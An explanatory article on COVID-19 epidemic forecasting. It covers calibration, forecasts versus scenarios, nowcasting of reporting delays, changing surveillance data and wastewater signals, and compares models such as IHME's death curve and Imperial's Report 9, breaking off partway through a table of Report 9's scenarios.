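# Forecasting epidemics under deep uncertainty: what COVID-19 showed about calibration and scenario planning

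## Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

Epidemic forecasting is the attempt to predict how many people an infectious disease will infect, send to hospital or kill, and to estimate how uncertain those predictions are. Hospitals use forecasts to plan beds and staff, and governments use them, along with much other evidence, to decide on vaccination campaigns and restrictions. COVID-19 has been the field's largest test so far. From early 2020, dozens of research teams published predictions, often weekly, while the virus mutated, governments closed and reopened businesses, and testing systems grew from almost nothing. Many of those predictions are still available with their original dates, so anyone can compare them with what happened.

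Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. Scenario planning is preparing for several possible futures without claiming to know which will happen. Forecasters needed calibration mostly for the coming weeks and scenario planning for the months beyond, and confusion between the two contributed to much of the public argument about pandemic models.

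### The waves and the modelling groups

The United States and England both have long records and had roughly parallel epidemic waves. In the table, a variant "takes over" when it causes more than half of infections.

| Wave | United States | England |
|---|---|---|
| First wave, spring 2020 | Deaths peak in April; a second surge follows in the South and West that summer | National lockdown from 23 March; deaths peak in April |
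| Winter 2020–21 | Peak in January 2021, mostly from older lineages; Alpha takes over in spring | Second lockdown from 5 November; Alpha takes over around December and drives a January peak |
| Delta, 2021 | Takes over around the start of July; wave peaks in late summer | Takes over in May; infections stay high through the autumn |
| Omicron, winter 2021–22 | Takes over in late December; admissions peak in January | Takes over in December; admissions peak around the new year |

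Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, describe two American collaborations that gathered the work of many teams. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which started in April 2020, collected forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths one to four weeks ahead. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub started in December 2020, and its teams used shared assumptions to project outcomes 12 to 52 weeks ahead.

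In the UK, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advised the government. Its modelling evidence came from the Scientific Pandemic Influenza Group on Modelling, Operational sub-group (SPI-M-O), in which university teams from Imperial College London, Warwick, Cambridge and elsewhere ran separate models and agreed a joint position. SPI-M-O's chair, Graham Medley, describes its output in *A consensus of evidence* (2022) as one stream of scientific evidence among several.

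### How an epidemic grows

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. When R is above 1, each round of infections is bigger than the last, so the epidemic grows; when R is below 1, the epidemic shrinks. If R stays constant, n rounds of infection multiply the number of new infections by Rⁿ.

Suppose 1,000 new infections spread for eight rounds, or generations. With R = 1.1, the eighth generation has about 2,100 infections, because 1.1⁸ is about 2.1. With R = 1.3, it has about 8,200. The two values of R differ by less than a fifth, but the outcomes differ almost fourfold. Real estimates of R were no more precise. In SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020), the modelling groups began their runs that October with values of R from 1.3 to 1.5. Over eight generations, new infections would rise about eightfold at 1.3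 and nearly 26-fold at 1.5.

How long eight generations last depends on the generation time, the interval between a person's infection and the infections they cause. The meta-analysis *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* gives pooled averages of 4.95 days for the original virus, 4.35 for Alpha, 3.65 for Delta and 2.99 for BA.1, the first Omicron subvariant to spread widely. Eight generations therefore took about 40 days in early 2020 and about 24 at the end of 2021. Estimates vary with the method. *Estimation of the incubation period and generation time of SARS-CoV-2* used contact tracing data from the Italian province of Reggio Emilia to estimate intrinsic generation times of 7.1 days for Alpha and 6.5 for Delta. The intrinsic generation time is the interval one would see if isolation and a shortage of uninfected contacts did not cut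 transmission short.

In practice, forecasters often infer R from how fast infections double. If g is the generation time, the doubling time is g × ln 2 ÷ ln R. In a statement from early November 2020, which the UK's public inquiry later published, SPI-M-O (2025) estimated that England had 58,000 to 83,000 new infections a day, doubling every 19 to 28 days. With a generation time of 4.95 days, those doubling times correspond to R values of about 1.20 and 1.13.

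After six weeks, the low starting figure with slow growth gives about 164,000 infections a day, and the high figure with fast growth gives about 384,000. The top of the range is then 2.3 times the bottom, up from 1.4 times at the start. The range widens even though the calculation holds R fixed throughout.

Nobody expects R to stay fixed for long, because people grow cautious, governments intervene, and infection and vaccination leave fewer people to infect. But while growth is fast, it matters more than most other factors. *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions*, which UK officials published on 24 December 2021, gives an example from a time when Omicron infections had recently been doubling about every two days. If Omicron were half as severe as Delta, one extra doubling would cancel the advantage, so hospital admissions would climb just as steeply, two days later. By the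 same reasoning, a variant one-tenth as severe, the mildest case in the modelling that SAGE considered that month, would delay admissions by less than a week. Severity still affects the final toll, because half the severity means half the admissions at the wave's peak.

### What will happen, and what would happen if

A forecast states what will happen, with probabilities that account for every source of uncertainty the forecaster knows of. If the government may close restaurants next week, a forecast has to allow for that. A scenario is a stated set of assumptions about the future, such as a level of vaccine uptake or the arrival of a new variant, with no claim that it will come true. A projection is a model's estimate of what would happen if a scenario held or current trends continued. Howerton and colleagues concede that forecasting and scenario work are not clearly separate. The cases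 that are hard to classify are mostly projections that readers mistake for forecasts.

SPI-M-O regularly produced six-week projections of hospital admissions and deaths, which it repeatedly described as "not forecasts or predictions". SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections and model descriptions* (2020) explains that the curves continued current trends and left out future changes in policy or behaviour. Because infections take time to lead to admissions or deaths, the data also could not fully reveal changes in transmission over the previous two to three weeks. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 7 October 2020* (2020) adds that the curves did not account for the season, which was an important omission in October.

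The 28 October slides in SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections and Scenarios* (2020) show a projection alongside two scenarios. The projection continued the trend, while the scenarios assumed that stringent measures would cut R to 0.6, starting on either 2 or 9 November. SPI-M-O considered 0.6 the most optimistic plausible value, close to the level of early April. If R would otherwise be 1.2, twice its value under the measures, each generation of delay roughly doubles infections on any later date. A week is about 1.4 generations, so a week's delay makes infections on any later date about 2.7 times as high. A minister can use this comparison to decide when to act, even if neither scenario occurs.

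The "not a forecast" label excuses less in the early weeks of a projection than in the later ones. According to SPI-M-O, a new measure takes one to two weeks to affect hospital admissions and three to four to affect deaths, and most of the people who will die in two weeks' time are already infected. A two-week projection of deaths is therefore effectively a forecast and can fairly be judged as one. By week six, new measures could have changed the number of deaths, so the label is meaningful. SPI-M-O also recommended its projections to readers who wanted to understand the near future, and it plotted old ones against later data, so some readers were bound to use them as forecasts.

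The UK's *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* says that true forecasts, such as weather forecasts, look only a few days ahead. American teams also used the word for predictions four weeks ahead, and their usage seems better. A statement is a forecast if its probabilities cover everything the forecaster knows could go differently. Looking further ahead makes this harder to do, but it doesn't change the definition.

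Forecasters usually express probabilities as prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. Coverage is the share of observations that fall inside. If 160 of a forecaster's two hundred 95% intervals contain the outcome, coverage is 80%, which suggests overconfidence. Good calibration requires coverage to match the stated probability at every level, so 50% intervals should contain about half the outcomes. The interval around a scenario projection is meant to contain the outcome with the stated probability only if the real world matches the scenario's assumptions.

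### Deep uncertainty

Using a prediction interval assumes that the uncertainty can be quantified. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight argued that the everyday use of "risk" mixes up two different things. He kept "risk" for cases where the chance can be measured, such as fire across thousands of insured houses, and used "uncertainty" for cases that no one can reliably quantify.

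Lempert, Popper and Bankes, three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, gave deep uncertainty its modern definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call uncertainty deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any one of the following: the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities of the key variables, or how to value the possible outcomes. They had century-long policy questions in mind, but an epidemic can become deeply uncertain within a couple of months, mainly because the model and the probabilities are unknown or disputed. Disagreement over values arises when somebody has to choose a policy.

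*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) adds a scale running from complete knowledge to total ignorance. Statistical uncertainty, which probabilities describe adequately, is near the top. Scenario uncertainty is lower, where analysts can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is. Recognised ignorance is lower still, where even the basis for drawing up the list is weak. The scale is useful because a single question can move along it. In October 2021, Omicron's severity was on no one's list. By mid-December, modellers were running cases from "as severe as Delta" down to a tenth of that, without knowing which to believe, and within days British data began to narrow the range.

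If forecasters refuse to give probabilities, a minister who has to act is likely to rely on their own, which will probably be worse. This is a good reason to forecast where forecasters have a track record. It is a weaker reason where they have none, because a precise-looking 95% interval would then convey unjustified confidence.

During COVID-19 deep uncertainty had four main sources.

**Model structure.** *Introduction to epidemiological modelling, October 2021*, a UK government guide, separates a model's parameters, which are its numerical inputs, from its structure, which determines what parameters it has. Structural uncertainty is doubt about the structure. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, simulated the entire Dutch population from 27 February to 25 March 2020 under 432 combinations of assumptions about symptoms,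 fatality, immunity and transmission. Multiple combinations reproduced the actual deaths and intensive-care admissions but differed greatly in how many people had caught the virus and how many were immune, which a government needs to know before relaxing restrictions. Most of the assumptions concerned parameter values, but one, whether some people who recover can catch the virus again, was structural.

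Agreement between models does not show that their shared assumptions are true. SPI-M-O was more confident when independent models gave similar answers, which is reasonable to the extent that the models are independent. But in its October 2020 winter scenarios, every model assumed complete and permanent immunity after infection, and the group warned that the size and timing of the peak were very sensitive to assumptions of this kind. Even perfect agreement between these models would not have been evidence that immunity lasts.

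**Changing data.** Forecasters can estimate a steady reporting delay and correct for it, but changes in the reporting process itself are a bigger problem. In October 2021 the UK Health Security Agency identified errors in testing, and one of the models behind the joint projections relied on case counts. SPI-M-O (2021) warned that the epidemic's recent course had become less clear and that its projections were more uncertain than usual.

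An epidemic forecast can change the epidemic it describes. A forecast of a sharp rise in cases may prompt a lockdown or lead people to stay home on their own, and the forecast then turns out wrong. Modellers can't use virology to predict what a government will decide. Even after the decision, *Epidemiological Modelling Frequently Asked Questions* counts people's response to a policy among the hardest things to capture in a model.

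**New variants.** A mutation can change R, the generation time, the severity and the protection from vaccines at once. SPI-M-O's *Medium-term projections, 2 December 2021* (2021) noted that they did not consider Omicron, which took over in England within weeks. Long-range projections were affected most. Howerton and colleagues found that an unanticipated variant arrived on average 22 weeks after the start of the US Scenario Modeling Hub's projections.

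### The first choice

Before picking a model, a forecaster has to decide whether a question calls for a forecast or a scenario. In most cases, the choice depends on how far ahead the answer lies and whether a decision made in the meantime could change it.

SPI-M-O offers a workable guide to how far ahead to forecast. Infections that have already happened determine much of the outcome up to three weeks ahead. By six weeks, the unknown effect of recent interventions also affects it, and beyond that the models are "quantitatively very uncertain". Modellers should therefore publish forecasts up to about three weeks ahead and scenarios beyond six weeks. In between, they should publish a forecast only if they can put honest probabilities on changes in policy and behaviour; otherwise, they should publish a projection and state what it holds constant. At any distance, if an open decision could change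 the outcome in time, they should publish one projection for each option.

Limits on how far ahead to forecast should depend on the virus and the outcome. Three weeks covered about four generations of the original virus but about seven of Omicron BA.1, so forecasts of infections should have had a shorter horizon in December 2021. Deaths lag infections by weeks whatever the variant, so they can be forecast slightly further ahead.

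At the end of October 2020, decision-makers in England needed forecasts, projections and scenarios for different questions. A hospital manager who wanted to know next week's admissions needed a forecast, because no new measure could change them that quickly. A minister choosing between 2 and 9 November to start new restrictions needed two projections to compare. An official asking about deaths in January needed scenarios. SPI-M-O's groups had just run some, with a peak of around 2,000 deaths a day in December if nothing changed. Their assumptions covered seasonal contact, immunity and the absence of new restrictions, but not a new variant, although Alpha was already spreading in Kent.

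## Working with data whose reporting keeps changing

The winter scenarios that SPI-M-O's groups ran in October 2020 had to start from the current state of the epidemic, which nobody could observe directly. Modellers inferred it from counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. All three counts arrived late, and what they included kept changing during the pandemic.

### What the counts measure

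A reported case is an infected person whose positive test reached the public health authorities. The count rises when infections rise, but also when tests become easier to get.

Hospital admissions depend less than case counts on who seeks a test, but their definition varied even within the UK, as SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (27 October 2021) shows. England counted patients who arrived with confirmed COVID-19 and inpatients diagnosed in the past 24 hours. Scotland also counted people who had tested positive up to 14 days before admission, but left out readmissions within 14 days of a positive test. A COVID-19 death generally meant a death within 28 days of a positive test. England had no time limit until August 2020, and introducing one cut the UK's official toll by more than 5,000.

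A change in transmission shows up in cases after about a week, sooner than in admissions or deaths. The reporting delay, the time between an event and its appearance in the published data, adds to this biological delay and ranged from hours to months.

The biological delay makes deaths easier to forecast than cases, because many of the people who will die in the next two weeks are already in the case or admission counts. Case forecasts have no earlier official count to draw on, and changes in testing distort case counts most. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that from September 2021 the Hub's main combined forecast covered only one week for cases and 14 days for admissions, but four weeks for deaths. The short horizon for cases was justified. According to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, coverage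 of the case forecasts' 95% intervals fell below 50% while the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing.

COVID-19 case reports gave little early warning of hospital admissions, though in principle they should have. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that trends in cases in California and Massachusetts ran only marginally ahead of trends in admissions, and that no model that included recent cases was consistently more accurate than one that used admissions alone. A later version of the study lists likely reasons. Hospitals found some cases only by testing people admitted for other conditions, and case reports could take longer to arrive when the health system was under strain.

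### Nowcasting step by step

A nowcast is an estimate of current counts that corrects for reports still to come. Actuaries developed the basic methods for insurance claims that arrive long after the accident.

The forecaster begins by estimating the usual reporting delay from older days, whose counts are now nearly complete. If a day three weeks ago ended up with 1,000 admissions, and hospitals had reported 300 of them by that evening, 600 by the next day and 900 by the day after, the counts were 30%, 60% and 90% complete. Averaging these percentages over several weeks of days gives the usual pattern. This requires saved copies of the data as they looked each day, because the current file shows only the final 1,000.

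The forecaster then divides each recent count by its expected completeness:

| Day | Reported so far | Usual completeness | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days ago | 900 | 90% | 1,000 |
| Yesterday | 630 | 60% | 1,050 |
| Today | 330 | 30% | 1,100 |

The raw series falls by almost two-thirds in two days, while the nowcast rises by 10%.

Now suppose that hospitals are overstretched and today's count of 330 is only 25% complete, rather than the assumed 30%. The true figure is then 1,320, not 1,100. The forecaster can't detect this from today's count alone, but will find out over the next few days as late reports arrive, or sooner if someone phones the hospitals.

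The forecast also has to account for uncertainty in completeness. If same-day completeness has recently varied between 25% and 35%, today's true count could be between about 940 and 1,320. A five-point error matters less for older days: 900 reports at 85% to 95% completeness imply between 950 and 1,060. Chance also affects which reports arrive first. Even if the forecaster knew that each report had exactly a 30% chance of arriving the same day, independently of the others, the 95% interval for today's count would still run from roughly 1,000 to 1,200.

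A good forecasting system draws many plausible values for how complete recent counts are, computes a nowcast from each and starts a separate forecast from each nowcast. Starting only from the central estimate ignores uncertainty that grows with every week of the forecast. Suppose one nowcast has daily counts rising from 1,000 to 1,100 in two days, while another has them rising from 1,000 to 1,320. If growth continued at those rates, counts two weeks later would be about 2,100 a day in the first case and 9,200 in the second. Three days of data are too few to fit a trend, but a longer series has the same weakness because its least complete days are also the most informative about current growth.

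### The German test

Most evaluations of nowcasting methods use past data, which leaves out the time pressure and sudden revisions of real work. In *Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany*, Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues (2023) tested methods in real time and registered their evaluation criteria in advance.

The target was Germany's seven-day hospitalisation incidence, the number of people per 100,000 whose infections local health authorities had registered over seven days and who went to hospital at any point. *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* explains that the statistic used the date the case was registered, so any wait between registration and admission added to the ordinary reporting delay. Same-day figures contained only 50–60% of the eventual total. The share rose to about 85% after two weeks, and more than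 3% was still missing after 70 days.

From November 2021, German governments used thresholds of 3, 6 and 9 per 100,000 to decide on restrictions, and they applied them to the first published value without correcting it. That value was more than 75% complete in Bremen but less than 50% complete in Saxony, so a published value of 3 corresponded to a final value of less than 4 in Bremen and more than 6 in Saxony. A fixed rule on published numbers is easy to write into law, but this one treated equally affected states differently.

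Eight teams from universities, public health institutes and a newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, took part. Every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022, they estimated the final value for that day and each of the previous 28, with 50%, 80% and 95% intervals. Wolffram and colleagues scored these estimates against the data available on 8 August 2022. They used the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalises wide intervals and observations that fall outside them, and compared each team's score with the score from using the latest published data uncorrected.

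Nowcasting was clearly worth doing, since most models cut the error by about 80%. The best model, from the Technical University of Ilmenau, cut it by about 90% in the national figures. An average of all the models did best for the most recent days.

The intervals were much less successful. The Ilmenau model's coverage was close to the stated levels at most distances. A simple model from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, which scaled up recent counts much as in the example above, also had good coverage for the last few days. The other six models were overconfident throughout, and for dates four weeks back some of their intervals contained hardly any of the final values.

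Most teams had assumed that no reports would arrive after about 40 days, so their nowcasts were slightly too low. The width of their intervals also depended on how they calculated them. The Ilmenau and Karlsruhe teams used the errors of their own past nowcasts, while most of the others relied on their models' internal estimates of uncertainty. When a Munich team later reran its nowcasts using past errors, its coverage improved. When the Karlsruhe team reran its nowcasts allowing for delays of up to 80 days, its intervals became slightly too wide. Both reruns were done in hindsight, but a forecaster can record past errors from the first day, so using them seems the easiest improvement to make.

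The best model was also lucky that two of its errors partly cancelled. It allowed for delays of up to 84 days, which was still a little too short, but it tended to overestimate the reports that would arrive within that window. The other models did poorly partly because of how the target was defined. When the researchers counted only hospitalisations reported within 40 days, most teams' scores and coverage improved, and the combined nowcasts clearly performed best.

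All eight models assumed that something would stay constant, and during the study reality broke the assumption at least four times:

- In mid-November 2021 overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony fell behind with their reports. Completeness dropped suddenly, and most models produced nowcasts that were too low. The organisers knew about the problem and put a warning on their website.
- On 12 and 13 January 2022 Bremen removed a batch of hospitalisations from its records, presumably because they were errors. Earlier nowcasts turned out too high.
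- After the Easter weekend of 2022, initial reporting was unusually low, and so were the nowcasts of 19 April. The next day one model produced an absurdly wide interval for Lower Saxony. It stretched the average of the models but left their median untouched.
- In January 2022 the Ilmenau model, which predicted hospitalisations from cases, ran too high. Omicron sent a smaller share of cases to hospital than Delta had, and the model assumed a constant share.

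Saxony is the 25% case from the worked example, and it came when admissions were high, which is when hospitals are most likely to fall behind on reporting. The Ilmenau model's trouble shows that adding a data source replaces one assumption with another. Using several sources helps forecasters most when those sources are unlikely to fail in the same week.

### When the reporting system changed

Nowcasting can handle a delay that varies within limits. Many of the pandemic's data problems were changes of a different kind.

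Backfill is the late addition of old events to the record. New Jersey added 1,854 probable deaths on 25 June 2020, and in February 2021 Ohio's health department announced that it had found about 4,000 deaths missing from its count. If an agency lists deaths by date of death, late additions go back to the right weeks, but recent days always look too low. If it lists them by date of report, recent days look complete, but an entire backlog is added to a single day. As Cramer and colleagues explain, the US Forecast Hub calculated weekly deaths as the difference between the cumulative totals on consecutive Saturdays, so a backlog counted toward the week in which it was reported.

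Suppose a state with 350 deaths a week adds a backlog of 1,400 older deaths to one week's report, bringing that week's total to 1,750. The Hub's simple baseline model, whose central forecast was the latest observed value, would predict about 1,750 again for the next week. A forecast of 350 for the backlog week would have described the epidemic correctly but fallen 1,400 short of the reported total, which was the forecast target.

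The UK Health Security Agency estimated that 43,000 people, mostly in the South West of England, may have received incorrect negative results from PCR tests, the standard laboratory test, between 2 September and 12 October 2021. That is about 1,000 people a day. Reported cases in the region would have understated infections during the error and jumped once it ended, even if infections were flat. Some infected people presumably also kept meeting others because they believed the result. Two of the models in the joint projections of 27 October used case data. SPI-M-O kept them in and noted the greater uncertainty on the South West charts.

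As rapid home tests spread in 2021 and 2022, official counts captured a smaller share of infections. Under-reporting has little effect on estimates of growth if its rate stays constant. If the authorities always learn of one infection in four, reported cases still double when infections double. But if infections grow by 10% a week while the share reported shrinks by 10% a week, reported cases fall by 1% a week and the epidemic appears flat.

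On 10 March 2023, Johns Hopkins University stopped collecting the case and death counts that the US Forecast Hub used. The Hub had already stopped producing combined forecasts of cases on 20 February and of deaths on 6 March, according to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub website, which left only forecasts of hospital admissions. The federal requirement for hospitals to report admissions lapsed at the end of April 2024, and the Hub stopped accepting submissions on 1 May. The requirement returned on 1 November 2024. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* describes the Hub, coordinated by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, as collecting weekly forecasts of new hospitalisations for the current week and the three that follow. Every submission includes a nowcast, because the current week's figure isn't yet known.

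### Archives, outlier rules and new targets

The easiest way to deal with changing data is to save it exactly as published each day. Without such an archive, nobody can estimate reporting delays or test fairly how a model would have performed. The German project kept dated versions of the hospital data, and from February 2021 the US Hub labelled the exact version of its files used for each combined forecast.

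Retrospective studies often lack the data as they stood when each forecast would have been made. *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data* (Alhassan, Karami and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on weekly virus levels in US sewage from 2022 to 2024. Each forecast used only earlier weeks, but all the figures came from a single release in October 2024, so they included any corrections the CDC had made by then. Smoothing can also leak later information into a forecast. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* (Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the official German smoothed curve for wastewater uses measurements from after each date, and replaces it with a curve that doesn't.

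The CDC archived weekly data snapshots for its own wastewater model, but its paper *Bayesian generative modeling for heterogeneous wastewater data applied to COVID-19 forecasting* reports that others can't fully reproduce the results because the site-level wastewater data are not public.

Outlier rules specify what to do when a number looks wrong. For the forecasts it submitted from February to April 2024, the CDC dropped a state's wastewater data if they looked anomalous and used admissions alone. If the admissions-only model was unreliable too, it submitted no forecast for the state. Staff recorded each choice and the reason for it, so others can check afterwards whether the exclusions helped. But real epidemics also produce implausible numbers. Omicron's two-day doubling time in December 2021 meant an elevenfold rise in a week, and a rule strict enough to catch every backlog would probably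 have rejected that rise too. Before removing a jump, a forecaster should check whether it also appears in other series and neighbouring areas, and whether the agency has announced a correction.

When a series becomes too unreliable, forecasters can switch targets, as the US Hub did when it moved from cases and deaths to admissions. Home testing affects admissions much less than cases. But admissions come later than cases and include people who went to hospital for other reasons. The 2024 lapse showed that reporting of admissions depends on a legal requirement too. A new target also has a short history, so early estimates of its reporting delay are poor.

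### Surveys and wastewater

The results of a random survey don't depend on who seeks a test. From April 2020 to March 2023, the UK's Office for National Statistics swabbed a random sample of households whether or not anyone felt ill. Home testing could not bias the results, which gave modellers an independent check on the case counts. But the survey was expensive and slow. People can test positive for weeks, so the share of the population testing positive changes direction later than new infections do, and collecting and analysing the swabs adds further delay.

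Wastewater monitoring is cheaper per person and also includes people who never take a test. Infected people shed virus in their stools, and laboratories measure it in samples taken where sewage enters a treatment plant. The US network grew from 209 sites in September 2020 to more than 1,500 by December 2022, covering about 47% of the population. The measurements need correction before use. For example, rain dilutes sewage, so the German programme multiplies the measured amount of virus by the ratio of the plant's current inflow to its normal dry-weather inflow.

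Virus levels in wastewater usually change before hospital admissions do. Alhassan and colleagues cite an analysis of 189 US plants in 2023–24 that found a lead of 2 to 12 days. An early signal doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because recent admissions already contain much of the same information. *Wastewater surveillance provides 10 days forecasting of COVID 19* (2023) reports a 15% gain in accuracy over models that used only clinical cases. Cases add little to forecasts of admissions, so the proper comparison is with a model that uses past admissions.

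Radermacher and colleagues tested whether wastewater data improved forecasts of hospitalisations in Germany from June 2022 to the end of 2023. Wastewater data led hospitalisations by up to eight days and correlated strongly with them, but adding it to the models did not significantly improve forecasts seven days ahead. The best model used only past hospitalisations and had an average error of 4.76%. Past hospitalisations are hardest to beat as a predictor one week ahead, so the result doesn't rule out improvements at longer horizons.

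*EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) jointly forecast hospital admissions and wastewater in Virginia up to four weeks ahead, from October 2021 to December 2023, and re-estimated the link between them every week. During surges, its 95% intervals for the fourth week contained 66% of outcomes, against 43% for a standard model that used only past admissions. The intervals were still far too narrow. Outside surges, the link between wastewater and admissions often weakened or reversed.

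It isn't clear how much of the gain came from the wastewater data. When the study added wastewater to the standard model, the forecasts were no better in surges (44%) and worse at other times. The joint model also had a different structure from the standard one, and the comparison did not include that structure without wastewater. The review *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* describes a study whose case forecasts improved on a naive baseline by 21% at one site and negligibly at another.

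On this evidence, wastewater data is worth adding when forecasters look several weeks ahead and admissions are rising, provided they also run a model without it and compare the scores. It is more valuable where clinical reporting has lapsed, because a rough signal is better than none. But new variants and rising immunity can change how much virus an infected person sheds and how likely they are to need hospital care, so forecasters must regularly re-estimate the relationship between wastewater levels and admissions, which requires at least some hospital data.

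Wastewater results also arrive late, sometimes by one or two weeks in Virginia. When Adiga and colleagues simulated such delays, the joint model lost some of its advantage but still beat the standard model that used admissions alone.

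## Choosing and combining models when the right structure is unknown

After correcting the recent counts, a forecaster needs a model to project them forward. Every model includes a guess about what makes epidemics rise and fall, and in 2020 nobody knew which guess was right for COVID-19.

### Four kinds of model

A compartmental model sorts the population into groups by infection status. The standard version, SEIR, has susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and recovered people. Each day's new infections are proportional to the number of infectious people multiplied by the share of the population that is still susceptible, so growth slows as susceptible people run out. The simplest SEIR model assumes that everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else, that recovered people stay immune and that contact rates never change. If R starts at 2.4 under those assumptions,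 the virus eventually infects about 88% of the population. Most versions used in practice split people by age or region and let R change over time, which is more realistic but adds more numbers to estimate.

An agent-based model simulates individual people, who live in households and travel to schools and workplaces. A modeller can close the simulated schools and see how the epidemic changes, whereas an SEIR model needs a separate estimate of how much closing schools would cut R. But the modeller has to specify who meets whom and how those habits change under each policy. For their simulation of the Dutch population, Koenen and colleagues judged that following each person's daily contacts would take too much computing, so they grouped people by age, home region and work region.

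A statistical trend model finds patterns in past counts and extends them, without representing susceptible people or the virus. It assumes that the next few weeks will relate to the last few as those did to the weeks before, which is often reasonable until the epidemic changes direction.

Curve-fitting starts from a shape for the whole epidemic, such as a bell, and adjusts its height, width and timing to match the data so far. The fitted curve always has a peak, because the modeller chose a shape that has one.

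These kinds of model can be combined. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, added a crude version of the SEIR mechanism to trend models. They multiplied each forecast value by e^(−θC), where C is the running total of forecast admissions and θ is a number estimated from past forecast errors. Suppose a trend model predicts 100, 150, 225 and 338 admissions over four weeks. With θ = 0.001, the adjusted forecasts are about 90, 117, 140 and 150, so growth has nearly stopped by the fourth week. In a retrospective test on US hospital admissions from October 2020 to September 2023, the adjustment cut the average error of three trend models by 8% to 13%, and by about 20% in the first Omicron wave. In a simulated epidemic, however, the estimate of θ stayed at zero until growth began to slow, so the method would have given no early warning of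 the first peak.

### The IHME death curve

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, released its first COVID-19 model in late March 2020. The model predicted deaths and the demand for hospital beds and ventilators in each US state, and officials cited it at White House press conferences.

According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, IHME's researchers avoided SEIR models, objecting that they generally projected millions of deaths in the US and Europe and could not account for people changing their behaviour. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that the researchers preferred to fit death counts because they thought deaths were more accurately reported than cases.

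IHME modeled cumulative deaths with the error function, a symmetrical S-shaped curve, so daily deaths follow a bell curve that falls exactly as fast as it rose. Nautilus' *Be wary of a model that shows a decline in COVID-19 deaths* (2020) gives the first headline numbers as a national peak of 2,271 deaths on 15 April and 81,114 deaths by August. A single bell curve with that peak and total has a standard deviation of about 14 days, so daily deaths would drop to about 330 four weeks after the peak. IHME's national curve was a sum of state curves and would have been somewhat less regular, but in mid-May the country was still recording well over 1,000 deaths a day.

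The symmetry was the weak point because an epidemic's rise and fall have different causes. With a generation time of five days and R at 2.5, infections double in under four days. If a lockdown then cuts R to 0.9, they take 33 days to halve. A bell curve can match the rise and peak of such an epidemic but will badly underestimate the deaths that follow.

*Learning as We Go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) tested the model on the easiest task, predicting the next day's deaths in each state.

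| Version of the IHME model | Days tested | States inside the next-day 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 March to 2 April | 24% to 49% |
| April updates | Six days, 4 to 29 April | 74% to 100% |
| May revision | 2 May | 45% |

The misses changed direction overnight. On 30 March, deaths were below the interval in 47% of states, and on 31 March they were above it in 51%. Uneven daily reporting probably explains part of this, but an interval for reported deaths has to allow for that unevenness. For 1 April, coverage also got worse as the forecasts used newer data. The intervals from three days before contained the outcome in 43% of states, those from two days before in 37%, and those from the previous day in 24%.

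Coverage improved in April mostly because IHME widened its intervals, while its central predictions got no more accurate. Marchant and colleagues doubted that such wide intervals were useful for policy. The wide intervals were still better than the March ones, since a hospital manager who sees them at least knows to prepare for several outcomes. In the May revision, IHME smoothed the death counts before fitting, and the intervals became narrow again. Marchant and colleagues point out that intervals for a smoothed trend understate the risk to a hospital, which has to cope with the actual number of patients each day.

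Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020), in *Caution Warranted*, criticized the structure of IHME's model. Quartz's *What the IHME COVID-19 model can and can't tell the US* quotes their complaint that the projections came from "a statistical model with no epidemiologic basis". The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the SEIR models IHME had rejected were better. Models with fixed contact rates overstated the coming wave because people and governments reacted.

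Schroeder (2021), in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions*, recounts that by early April IHME expected about 60,000 deaths in a first wave ending in May. On 4 May it raised its projection to 135,000. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Tracking COVID-19 models can feel like a brutal roller coaster*, IHME attributed the increase partly to better data on deaths, hospitalisations, cases and people's movements. But it had also changed the model, and now fitted an SEIR model to its estimates of death rates. It later replaced the fixed curve with splines, which can bend to follow the data. By late May the official US toll was nearing 100,000.

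### Report 9

Imperial College London published the best-known projection of the pandemic, *Report 9*, on 16 March 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) adapted an agent-based model they had developed for influenza planning. Its simulated people caught the virus in households, in schools and workplaces, and in the wider community, with about a third of transmission in each. The main runs assumed that R would be 2.4 without any measures and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

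The table gives the main scenarios for Great Britain. Surge capacity was about 5,000 critical-care beds.

| Scenario | Deaths | Peak critical-care demand |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
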